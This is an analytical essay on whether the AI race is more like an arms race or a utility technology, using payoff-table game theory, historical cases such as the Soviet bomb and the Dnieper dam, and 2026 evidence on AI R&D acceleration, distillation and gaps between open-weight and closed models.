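# Arms Race or Utility? How Fear of a Leading AI Developer Affects Cooperation Between Rivals

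## What an arms race and a utility mean for a developer that falls behind

The "AI race" is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects whose models are among the most capable in existence. How hard they race, and whether they can agree to slow down, depends a good deal on what happens to the one that comes second. The consequences of coming second have varied widely with earlier technologies. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in both electricity and the atomic bomb, but trailing in the bomb put it at a far greater disadvantage.

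### Second in electricity, second in the bomb

In the 1920s the Soviet government began to close its gap in electricity by buying American equipment and expertise. According to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, it hired the American engineer Hugh Cooper as chief consultant for a hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper River, bought the turbines from a Virginia shipyard and ordered five of the nine generators from General Electric. About 70 percent of the hydroelectric equipment was American, and it was modern. In 1930 Time reported that General Electric had begun building the four largest hydroelectric generators in the world, all for the Dnieper. Construction of the dam started in 1927 and the station was running in 1932. Much of the burden fell on peasants, whom the regime drove to produce the grain, timber and minerals that it traded for foreign machinery. But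 the United States, the leader in the technology, was willing to sell, which mattered because the Soviet Union relied heavily in the Second World War on the industry it had built with American help.

Nobody would sell the Soviet Union an atomic bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria in charge of all work on atomic energy and the bomb. The order barred outsiders from asking about the new atomic directorate's work and required Beria to organise foreign intelligence on the bomb. The first Soviet test came four years later, on 29 August 1949, and Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* attributes that speed to immense espionage against the American project.

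It is not obvious how much those four years mattered. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much of a difference in the Cold War. Japan was at war with the only country that had the bomb, and lost two cities to it. The Soviet Union spent heavily but was at peace with that country and remained a great power. The harm from being second therefore depends on relations between the rivals as well as on the weapon.

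The blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that bombs and power stations differ because a country either had the atomic bomb or did not, and no slightly worse version could destroy half a city. When the United States built stealth bombers, by contrast, its enemies still had planes, only less stealthy ones. Nobody won a race for electricity as the United States won the race for the bomb. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The essay, written before GPT-5, likens AI to the stealth bomber, except in a scenario where AI systems improve themselves so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming.

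### The scale between them

Arms-race and utility technologies differ in how much a developer loses by holding back while its rival races. With an arms-race technology, a rival's lead can be decisive, so being second is very damaging. A utility technology, like electricity, spreads widely from its inventors to rivals and users. This spread, called diffusion, makes a rival's lead only a minor disadvantage. The two types are ends of a scale, with the stealth bomber somewhere in the middle.

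*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), contains a formula that can serve as such a scale. A country's security payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". At ψ = 0, the rival's progress does not affect the country's payoff. At ψ = 1, only the gap between the two matters, so an equal advance by both leaves neither better off, and above 1 it leaves both worse off. The paper concludes that rivals will cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for accidents, so a country that slows down lowers its own payoff at every value of ψ, even zero. The formula would need to include the danger that the rivals share to show when holding back makes sense.

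"Utility" also has an everyday meaning, which is different from the one used here. A local power or water company is often a regulated utility, meaning that it supplies an essential service, often as a monopoly, and a public authority sets its prices or terms of access. Cars and computers spread to every developed country without becoming regulated utilities. Someone who wants the government to regulate an AI company like a power company may think that being second in AI does a developer little harm or a lot.

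A technology can also sit at different points on the scale for companies and for countries. Edison made a fortune from electricity, but that did not make the United States dominant. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy. The leading AI companies are fighting over market share, where one company's gain is mostly another's loss, but the paper warns against assuming that their governments are in the same position.

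The companies' contest is not purely zero-sum. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. The first effect is larger, so both earn more when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the firms consider no other harm from it. A government has a further reason for caution, because it answers for the citizens an accident would hurt. But it may also have more to lose by falling behind, since its country might lose its independence, whereas a company can go bankrupt. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligent AI could replace today's international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

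### A game with two developers

A small game shows how what a developer should do depends on how much it loses by falling behind. Two developers, A and B, each choose Slow or Fast without knowing the other's choice. If both go Slow, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one goes Fast, it gets 10 + G − d and the other gets 10 − L − d. If both go Fast, each gets 10 − D.

G is the gain from leading, and L is the loss from lagging. The shared risk is the harm each player expects from accidents, which is d if one developer races and D if both do. Throughout, d = 3 and D = 6, so a second racer doubles the expected harm. All these numbers are invented to show the logic and are not estimates about AI. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

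With a utility technology, G and L are small. Let both be 1:

| G = 1, L = 1 | B goes Slow | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Slow** | 10, 10 | 6, 8 |
| **A goes Fast** | 8, 6 | 4, 4 |

If B goes Slow, A gets 10 by going Slow and 8 by going Fast. If B goes Fast, A gets 6 by going Slow and 4 by going Fast. Slow is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so neither needs a treaty or trust in the other to choose it. A developer that races alone gets more than its rival, 8 to 6, but less than the 10 it would have got by going Slow.

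Now let lagging hurt more, and leave the gain from leading where it was:

| G = 1, L = 5 | B goes Slow | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Slow** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A goes Fast** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Going Slow is still the best reply to a Slow rival, but against a Fast rival A now gets 4 by going Fast and only 2 by going Slow. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. The outcomes where both go Slow and where both go Fast are stable, because neither developer can do better by switching alone. The two may therefore race even though neither wants to exploit the other.

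At the arms-race end, leading brings a great deal and lagging costs as much:

| G = 10, L = 10 | B goes Slow | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Slow** | 10, 10 | −3, 17 |
| **A goes Fast** | 17, −3 | 4, 4 |

Fast is now better whatever B does, with a payoff of 17 against 10 if B goes Slow and 4 against −3 if B goes Fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers race and get 4 when they could each have had 10 by going Slow together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar table to present the case for racing, which it then disputes, and cautions that only the ordering of the numbers matters.

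### When Slow is the better choice

Two comparisons decide which game the developers are in. If the rival goes Slow, a developer gets 10 by going Slow and 10 + G − d by going Fast. Slow is the best reply when 10 is the larger number, which means when

G < d.

If the rival goes Fast, the developer gets 10 − L − d by going Slow and 10 − D by going Fast. Slow is the best reply when

L < D − d.

With d = 3 and D = 6, both thresholds happen to be 3. The first table meets both conditions, the second meets only G < d, and the third meets neither. In a fourth case, the gain from leading is large and the cost of lagging is small. This is the game of chicken, in which each developer would like to be the only one racing.

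Under the second condition, a developer facing a Fast rival should consider how much extra harm its own racing would add, D − d, rather than the total size of the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, in which the second developer to reach artificial general intelligence gets almost nothing and waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely. In the game here, D then equals d, so any loss from lagging makes Fast the better reply, however terrible the accident. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can still protect itself by threatening a second strike, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

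When lagging is harmful, the first condition separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, and researchers disagree about which describes rival states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, argue for a trust dilemma because a race raises the threat of great-power war and of losing control of AI, which makes restraint by both sides the only sound strategy. In the game's terms, they hold that d is larger than G.

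In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that B will go Slow leaves A with as much reason to race as before (17 against 10 in the third table), so the two would need something that changes the payoffs, such as penalties or repeated dealings. In the assurance game, the same proof is enough for A to go Slow too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, the easier problem.

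How much assurance a developer needs before going Slow depends on L. Suppose A thinks B will go Slow with probability p. In the second table, A expects 10p + 2(1 − p) from going Slow and 8p + 4(1 − p) from going Fast, so Slow is better when p is above one half. If L rises from 5 to 10 and G stays at 1, p has to exceed 7/9, or about 78 percent. Both developers still prefer mutual restraint, but each will now race if it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other will.

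### Acting on believed payoffs

The p in that calculation is a belief, and it can be badly wrong. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes two American crash programmes that rested on such errors. The physicist Leo Szilárd and many of his colleagues pressed for an atomic bomb because they thought they were racing Hitler, but Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. An intelligence estimate of June 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Szilárd was wrong about what Germany was doing, but he had good reason to dread a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, and falling behind would have been so dangerous that even a fairly small chance of a German programme would have justified the effort.

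Developers can be just as wrong about G and L, and they choose based on the payoffs they believe are true. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists mistaken beliefs about the value of cooperating as one source of such problems. Suppose the first table is the true one, but both developers believe the third. Both race, and each gets 4 where it could have had 10. The result doesn't reveal the error, because G and L don't affect the payoffs when both go Fast, so each developer gets the 4 it expected. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If a developer believes L is 1 when it is 10, and goes Slow against a Fast rival, it expects 6 and gets −3.

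## How a technical lead could become decisive

Falling behind seriously harms a developer only if its rival's lead lasts, or if the rival can do something irreversible before the lead fades. Technical leads usually fade, so anyone who classifies AI as an arms-race technology has to explain why a lead in AI might not.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, in which a project has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argues that the chance of this depends heavily on the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from about human level to far beyond it. Competing projects are typically a few months to a few years apart. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts decades,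 several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts some months, either could happen. A six-month lead might therefore be decisive if the takeoff also lasts six months, but trivial if it lasts ten years.

People who want the United States to win a race for such AI rarely use Bostrom's term, as Mateusz points out in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". These phrases mean much the same thing, but neither explains how a lead of months would grow into such an advantage.

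### AI that improves AI

A short lead could grow fastest through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour increases total research effort, unless researchers run short of computing power for experiments. More effort then produces more capable AI. The loop speeds up only if all three steps stay strong. It could weaken because discoveries get harder, or because some improvements work only in very large training runs, which extra labour cannot make cheaper.

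The rival must also be slower to benefit. If the leader's research speeds up first, a head start of a few months may be decisive, as a small example shows.

Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B. Measure capability in months of progress at their present pace, so that A stands at 6, B stands at 0 and each adds one unit a month. AI then speeds up their research. With a strong speed-up, a lab's pace rises by 0.1 every month and reaches 2.2 after a year. With a weak one it rises by 0.05 every month and reaches 1.6. After T months the strong speed-up has added T + 0.05T² units, and the weak one T + 0.025T². These numbers are only illustrative. The table gives A's lead in units of capability:

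| Speed-up | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, B weak | 6 | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| Both strong, starting now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A weak, B strong | 6 | 2.4 | −8.4 (B leads) |
| Both strong, B starting six months later | 6 | 11.4 | 18.6 |

The capability gap grows when A works faster than B and shrinks when B works faster than A. If both speed up equally from today, the gap stays at 6, but B needs less time to cover it. After a year, B needs only about 2.6 months to reach A's level at that point, instead of six.

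The last row gives the strongest support for treating AI as an arms-race technology. The labs are equally good, and B takes every step exactly six months after A does. But the gap between them still triples in two years, because A makes more progress in each half-year than in the one before.

A partly controls whether B's speed-up starts late. If A sells access to its best model, B's researchers can use it too, and the labs move towards the second row. To stay in the last row, A has to keep the model to itself, give up the revenue, and hope that B can't get something nearly as good from open-weight models or by distillation.

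### The evidence of 2026

By late 2026 there was good evidence that the loop had started in at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed source. Staff from METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

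The estimate uses an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

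Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions are a reason to treat the estimate with caution, but they also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy some of what it does.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at roughly double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed it. A few days earlier, Anthropic had stated more cautiously in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives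 superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI's data point the same way, though they are harder to interpret. In November it published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The figures cover pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

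A more mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. This fits the data fairly well, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they were almost three years apart. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve would not last, because OpenAI could clear such a backlog only once.

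Broader capability indices do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up that METR found several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. On a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, although Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Many people moved their forecasts for advanced AI earlier because of METR's report, so those forecasts should not count as separate confirmation of the speed-up.

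Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon do all of the research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating into an intelligence explosion. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

### Whether the leader is pulling away

All of these measurements compare a developer, or the whole field, with its own past. But a decisive lead requires a gap between developers, and in the example above both labs could more than double their pace without changing the gap.

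METR's estimate for Anthropic falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Neither explanation is much evidence about whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals.

The acceleration may also be a follower catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), looked at the same kind of index lab by lab. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab's pace doubled once, so the frontier did not speed up fourfold. Anthropic may simply have been a year late in gaining from large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and reward.

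If that is right, AI assistance explains less of the speed-up than METR thinks. Even if METR is right about the cause, a lead of about a year in a major training method did not last. OpenAI pulled ahead after 2024, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

Pretraining loss can't settle who is ahead. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, and that it leaves out everything after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Loss falls in both curves, but that doesn't show how far apart the companies are.

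### Profits that buy computing power

A lead could also grow through money. The developer with the best model would earn the most and could spend those earnings on chips to train and run the next model. This would shut rivals out only if the leader's profits came from its technical lead and investors were unwilling to fund a developer that is behind. Price competition makes the first condition less likely to hold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects prices to be below the value of the service because competition from open-source models is fierce.

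Revenue has compounded. By Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But at least over this period, being ahead in sales did not keep a competitor out. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year, while that of Anthropic, the smaller company, was growing tenfold. At those rates, a company with a third of its rival's revenue catches up in about a year.

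*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines when such a lead between two countries or blocs would last. An economic advantage is decisive if the economy itself keeps widening it until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. The definition concerns income and does not imply that the leader can force anyone to do anything.

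In the model the leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades, and Sytsma follows the two economies for 20 years. Three gaps between them matter: the quality of their AI (x), how widely their economies use it (z), and their stock of hardware. While hardware is plentiful and after the head start has faded, two equations are enough:

yearly change in x = ax + bz

yearly change in z = cx + kz

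Here a and k are the rates at which the gaps change by themselves. They are negative if imitation and catch-up shrink the gaps; with a = −0.14, the quality gap would halve in about five years. The coefficient b stands for learning by doing, since wider use of AI generates data that improve it, and c for the way better AI encourages wider use. The lead fades if

a + k < 0 and ak > bc.

For the follower to catch up, the forces that shrink the gaps have to outweigh the two feedbacks between them. Sytsma gives an example of AI development hitting a wall, with a and k both −0.25, b = 0.05 and c = 0.1. Then ak is 0.0625 and bc only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another example, a and k are both −0.2, but b and c are both 0.9. Each gap would shrink quickly without the feedbacks, but bc is 0.81 and ak only 0.04, so the lead grows. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel, and it doesn't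 require recursive self-improvement. With recursive self-improvement, a is positive, and since Sytsma always takes k to be negative, the lead must grow.

A hardware shortage slows the leader by limiting how widely it can use its AI, but it can become a barrier for the follower if the leader spends its extra income on hardware. Let m be the strength of that reinvestment and h the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when bm > a(h + m). With b = 0.9, m = 0.1 and both a and h at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. Slower investment delays this result and gives the follower more time, but it does not make an unstable system stable.

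Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 21 percent, the lead faded. In just over half (2,024 simulations), the leader ended up at least 100 times richer than the follower. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. The share of simulations with a gap of at least 100 times ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. A longer head start hardly changed how often leads faded, but it made the lasting ones more extreme.

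The headline share depends heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *a* uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight draws included recursive self-improvement, and in all of those the lead had to grow. Of the 2,024 extreme cases, in which the leader became 100 times richer, 1,942 included recursive self-improvement. This implies that the leader became that much richer in more than three quarters of the simulations with recursive self-improvement and in only 5 or 6 percent of the others. Of the 82 extreme cases without it, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the flywheel.

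The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on the point in dispute. Sytsma reached it by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. If the follower automates its research a few months later, or copies more, the number falls. Sytsma also assumes a constant rate of catch-up. If followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would become very large but then stop growing.

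Even the extreme outcomes take a long time. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short essay on the study of the same name, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with recursive self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The follower therefore has time to respond, but a late response may not work. Sytsma tested a package of measures against the leader's chips, supply chains and use of AI, starting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93 percent of cases without recursive self-improvement, but in only 12 percent with it.

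The model leaves out alliances, accidents and misuse, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. It is best read as identifying the conditions for economic dominance on this scale, which is likely if an AI lead reinforces itself and the follower can't share in that process, and uncommon otherwise.

### Control of chips and of access to models

A leader could also try to stop its rival from catching up. Chips are the obvious target because factories take so long to build. Sytsma cites sources that give 2.5 to 6.5 years for a semiconductor plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre, and models a hardware gap as halving in roughly two to seven years. A country that cut its rival off from advanced chips could therefore gain a lead of years, while the best AI models are now only months apart. This would work only if the country controlled a supply that its rival could not replace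 or get round, and if AI progress continued to depend on large amounts of computing power.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* accepts this as evidence that efficiency can close a gap in capability. But a country also needs chips to run AI throughout its economy, and cheaper training does not provide them. Export controls may therefore limit how widely a rival uses AI even when they do not hold back its best model.

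Chip controls are a tool for governments, but a company can withhold its models, either by keeping the best one for its own research or by refusing to sell it to competitors. This works only until someone else offers a comparable model, so the leader has to turn its advantage into something more lasting before then. Withholding a model also loses sales, which makes it harder to use profits to build a decisive lead.

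### Military and cyber superiority

The last route most resembles the case of the atomic bomb. A temporary lead in AI would give one state a military advantage, which it would use to stop others from catching up. The largest obstacle is nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate is hard to coerce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes two ways around it that worry some analysts. AI might find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile.

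Sensors or interceptors would have to work almost perfectly to be decisive, because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A state would also need time to build and deploy the systems, however quickly its AI designed them. Its technical lead would have to last until they were in place, which would probably take years unless AI also sped up manufacturing.

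Cyber operations need less hardware and could work within a much shorter lead. An attacker might secretly get into a rival's systems, so that the rival entered a crisis without knowing its defences were compromised. To be decisive, though, the attack would have to disable the rival's AI projects or weapons permanently. A rival that expected such an attack might also respond with sabotage or an attack of its own.

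### The separate premises

Mateusz separates several claims that arguments for racing tend to treat as one. The first is that it is possible to build an AI that could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. A stronger claim is that the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment. The others are that American dominance would be good and that racing is the best way to achieve it, given how rivals would react. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt that any country can get such an AI in time.

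The claim about timing depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, and Mateusz objects that nobody knows what starts the process or where it stops. The evidence from 2026 has weakened that objection, since AI is now speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it doesn't show where the process stops or that one developer will reach recursive self-improvement alone. Two developers that reach it within weeks of each other may both become extremely powerful without either being able to dominate the other.

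Even great superiority may not be decisive. Mateusz points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently turned away outsiders. The island is weak evidence, as Mateusz partly concedes, because industrialised countries have little to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they show the limits of power over a population rather than over a rival's data centres. Stopping a competitor's AI programme might take much less than governing its country.

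The leader also has to recognise its advantage and be willing to use it before it fades. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so a government might not know how far ahead it is. It might also find the loss of life unacceptable. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet atomic programme.

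A lead could fail all of these tests and still harm the country behind. Mateusz considers a United States that could win a war against all its main rivals, but only with heavy losses, or one that simply gets better terms in negotiations. Neither amounts to world domination, but a government that expected a rival to gain such a lead could still think racing worthwhile.

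## How a technical lead wears away

AI developers have so far struggled to stay ahead for long. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year, and most leads since then have been shorter. A model also does little for a country until its firms, hospitals and offices have learned to use it, which takes much longer than building a model to match it. A country six months behind in building models may therefore be just as far along in using them. If so, a country loses little by lagging (L in the game above is small), and AI belongs near the utility end of the scale.

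### How rivals catch up

Much of the knowledge was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it before Google had a comparable product. In January 2025, DeepSeek explained how it had trained its R1 model. But companies have grown more guarded, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

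Staff can take unpublished know-how to their next job. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. But a company can recover from losing staff. In the summer of 2026 SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, put Google's odds of returning to the frontier at zero, partly because so many people had left its reinforcement learning teams. By the end of October Google had the top-ranked model.

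A developer can also learn from a rival's product through distillation, in which it asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

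It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models. They have begun to act together against distillation.

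A follower can avoid most of this work by downloading an open-weight model and training it further. Stealing a closed model would save the same work, because its trained parameters are files that someone can copy. The Soviet bomb project shows how much espionage can achieve even when the leader shares nothing. But a thief would get only one generation of the model, and would need enough chips to run it and enough knowledge to build the next one.

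Falling costs help followers too. Suppose the leader spends R times as much on training as the follower, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of f each year. If the follower's budget stays the same, it reaches the leader's present level after

log R / log f years.

For example, a leader that spends nine times as much as its follower would be two years ahead if costs fall threefold a year, and one year ahead if they fall ninefold. The formula assumes that the follower benefits from every improvement in efficiency, but a discovery that the leader keeps secret lowers only the leader's costs.

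### The gap in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. In the autumn of 2026, first place on the index changed hands at least twice in about three weeks.

At the start of September Google's best model ranked tenth. Meta's chief AI officer had mocked the company online, writing "gemini who?" (Fortune, 2026). When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 (凤凰网, *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一*, 2026). A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November Google had Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 but ranked third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis,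 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

A single release can thus reorder the three companies. But the ranking depends on release timing as well as research quality. Google had expected to ship a flagship model in June and was still testing it in September, so its low rank that month probably understated what it could do. The index also leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use. These matter most for the argument about recursive self-improvement, because a developer could use models that no outsider had tested to build their successors.

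Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by calculating how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 separate benchmarks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
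|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Its capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 2–3.5 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to be cautious about the lower estimates of the lead. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, and open-weight developers may do so more often. Old tests can also hide a gap, because a benchmark no longer separates models once most of them have effectively solved it, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) points out.

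The sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and then shrank. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Over a longer period, open models have clearly become faster at catching up. By SemiAnalysis' composite score, they took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then about 16 months old, but they almost matched GPT-4o within about seven months of its release.

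A follower can be well behind on average and still have the better product for some customers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses another Artificial Analysis index, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model at the beginning of December. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had come third among all models in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, K3.1 Pro scored 1678 on a test of office work, while Gemini 4 Carbon, then the overall leader, scored 1609.

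All these figures compare public releases. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the open-weight developer releases immediately, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays steady, as in the example of the two labs. The scores also don't measure how much AI a country has the chips to run.

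### Using a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than others do. These technologies keep improving, but economies must make many complementary changes before they benefit. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding says the United States is ahead of China in spreading such technologies.

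One of Ding's cases is the United States overtaking Britain between about 1870 and 1914. Ding emphasises American machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts. The methods spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. By the early twentieth century, American factories used about twice as much machine power per worker as British ones. The more familiar explanation is the rise of new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. But Germany was at least as strong in those industries, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, so if they had been decisive, Germany should have had the advantage.

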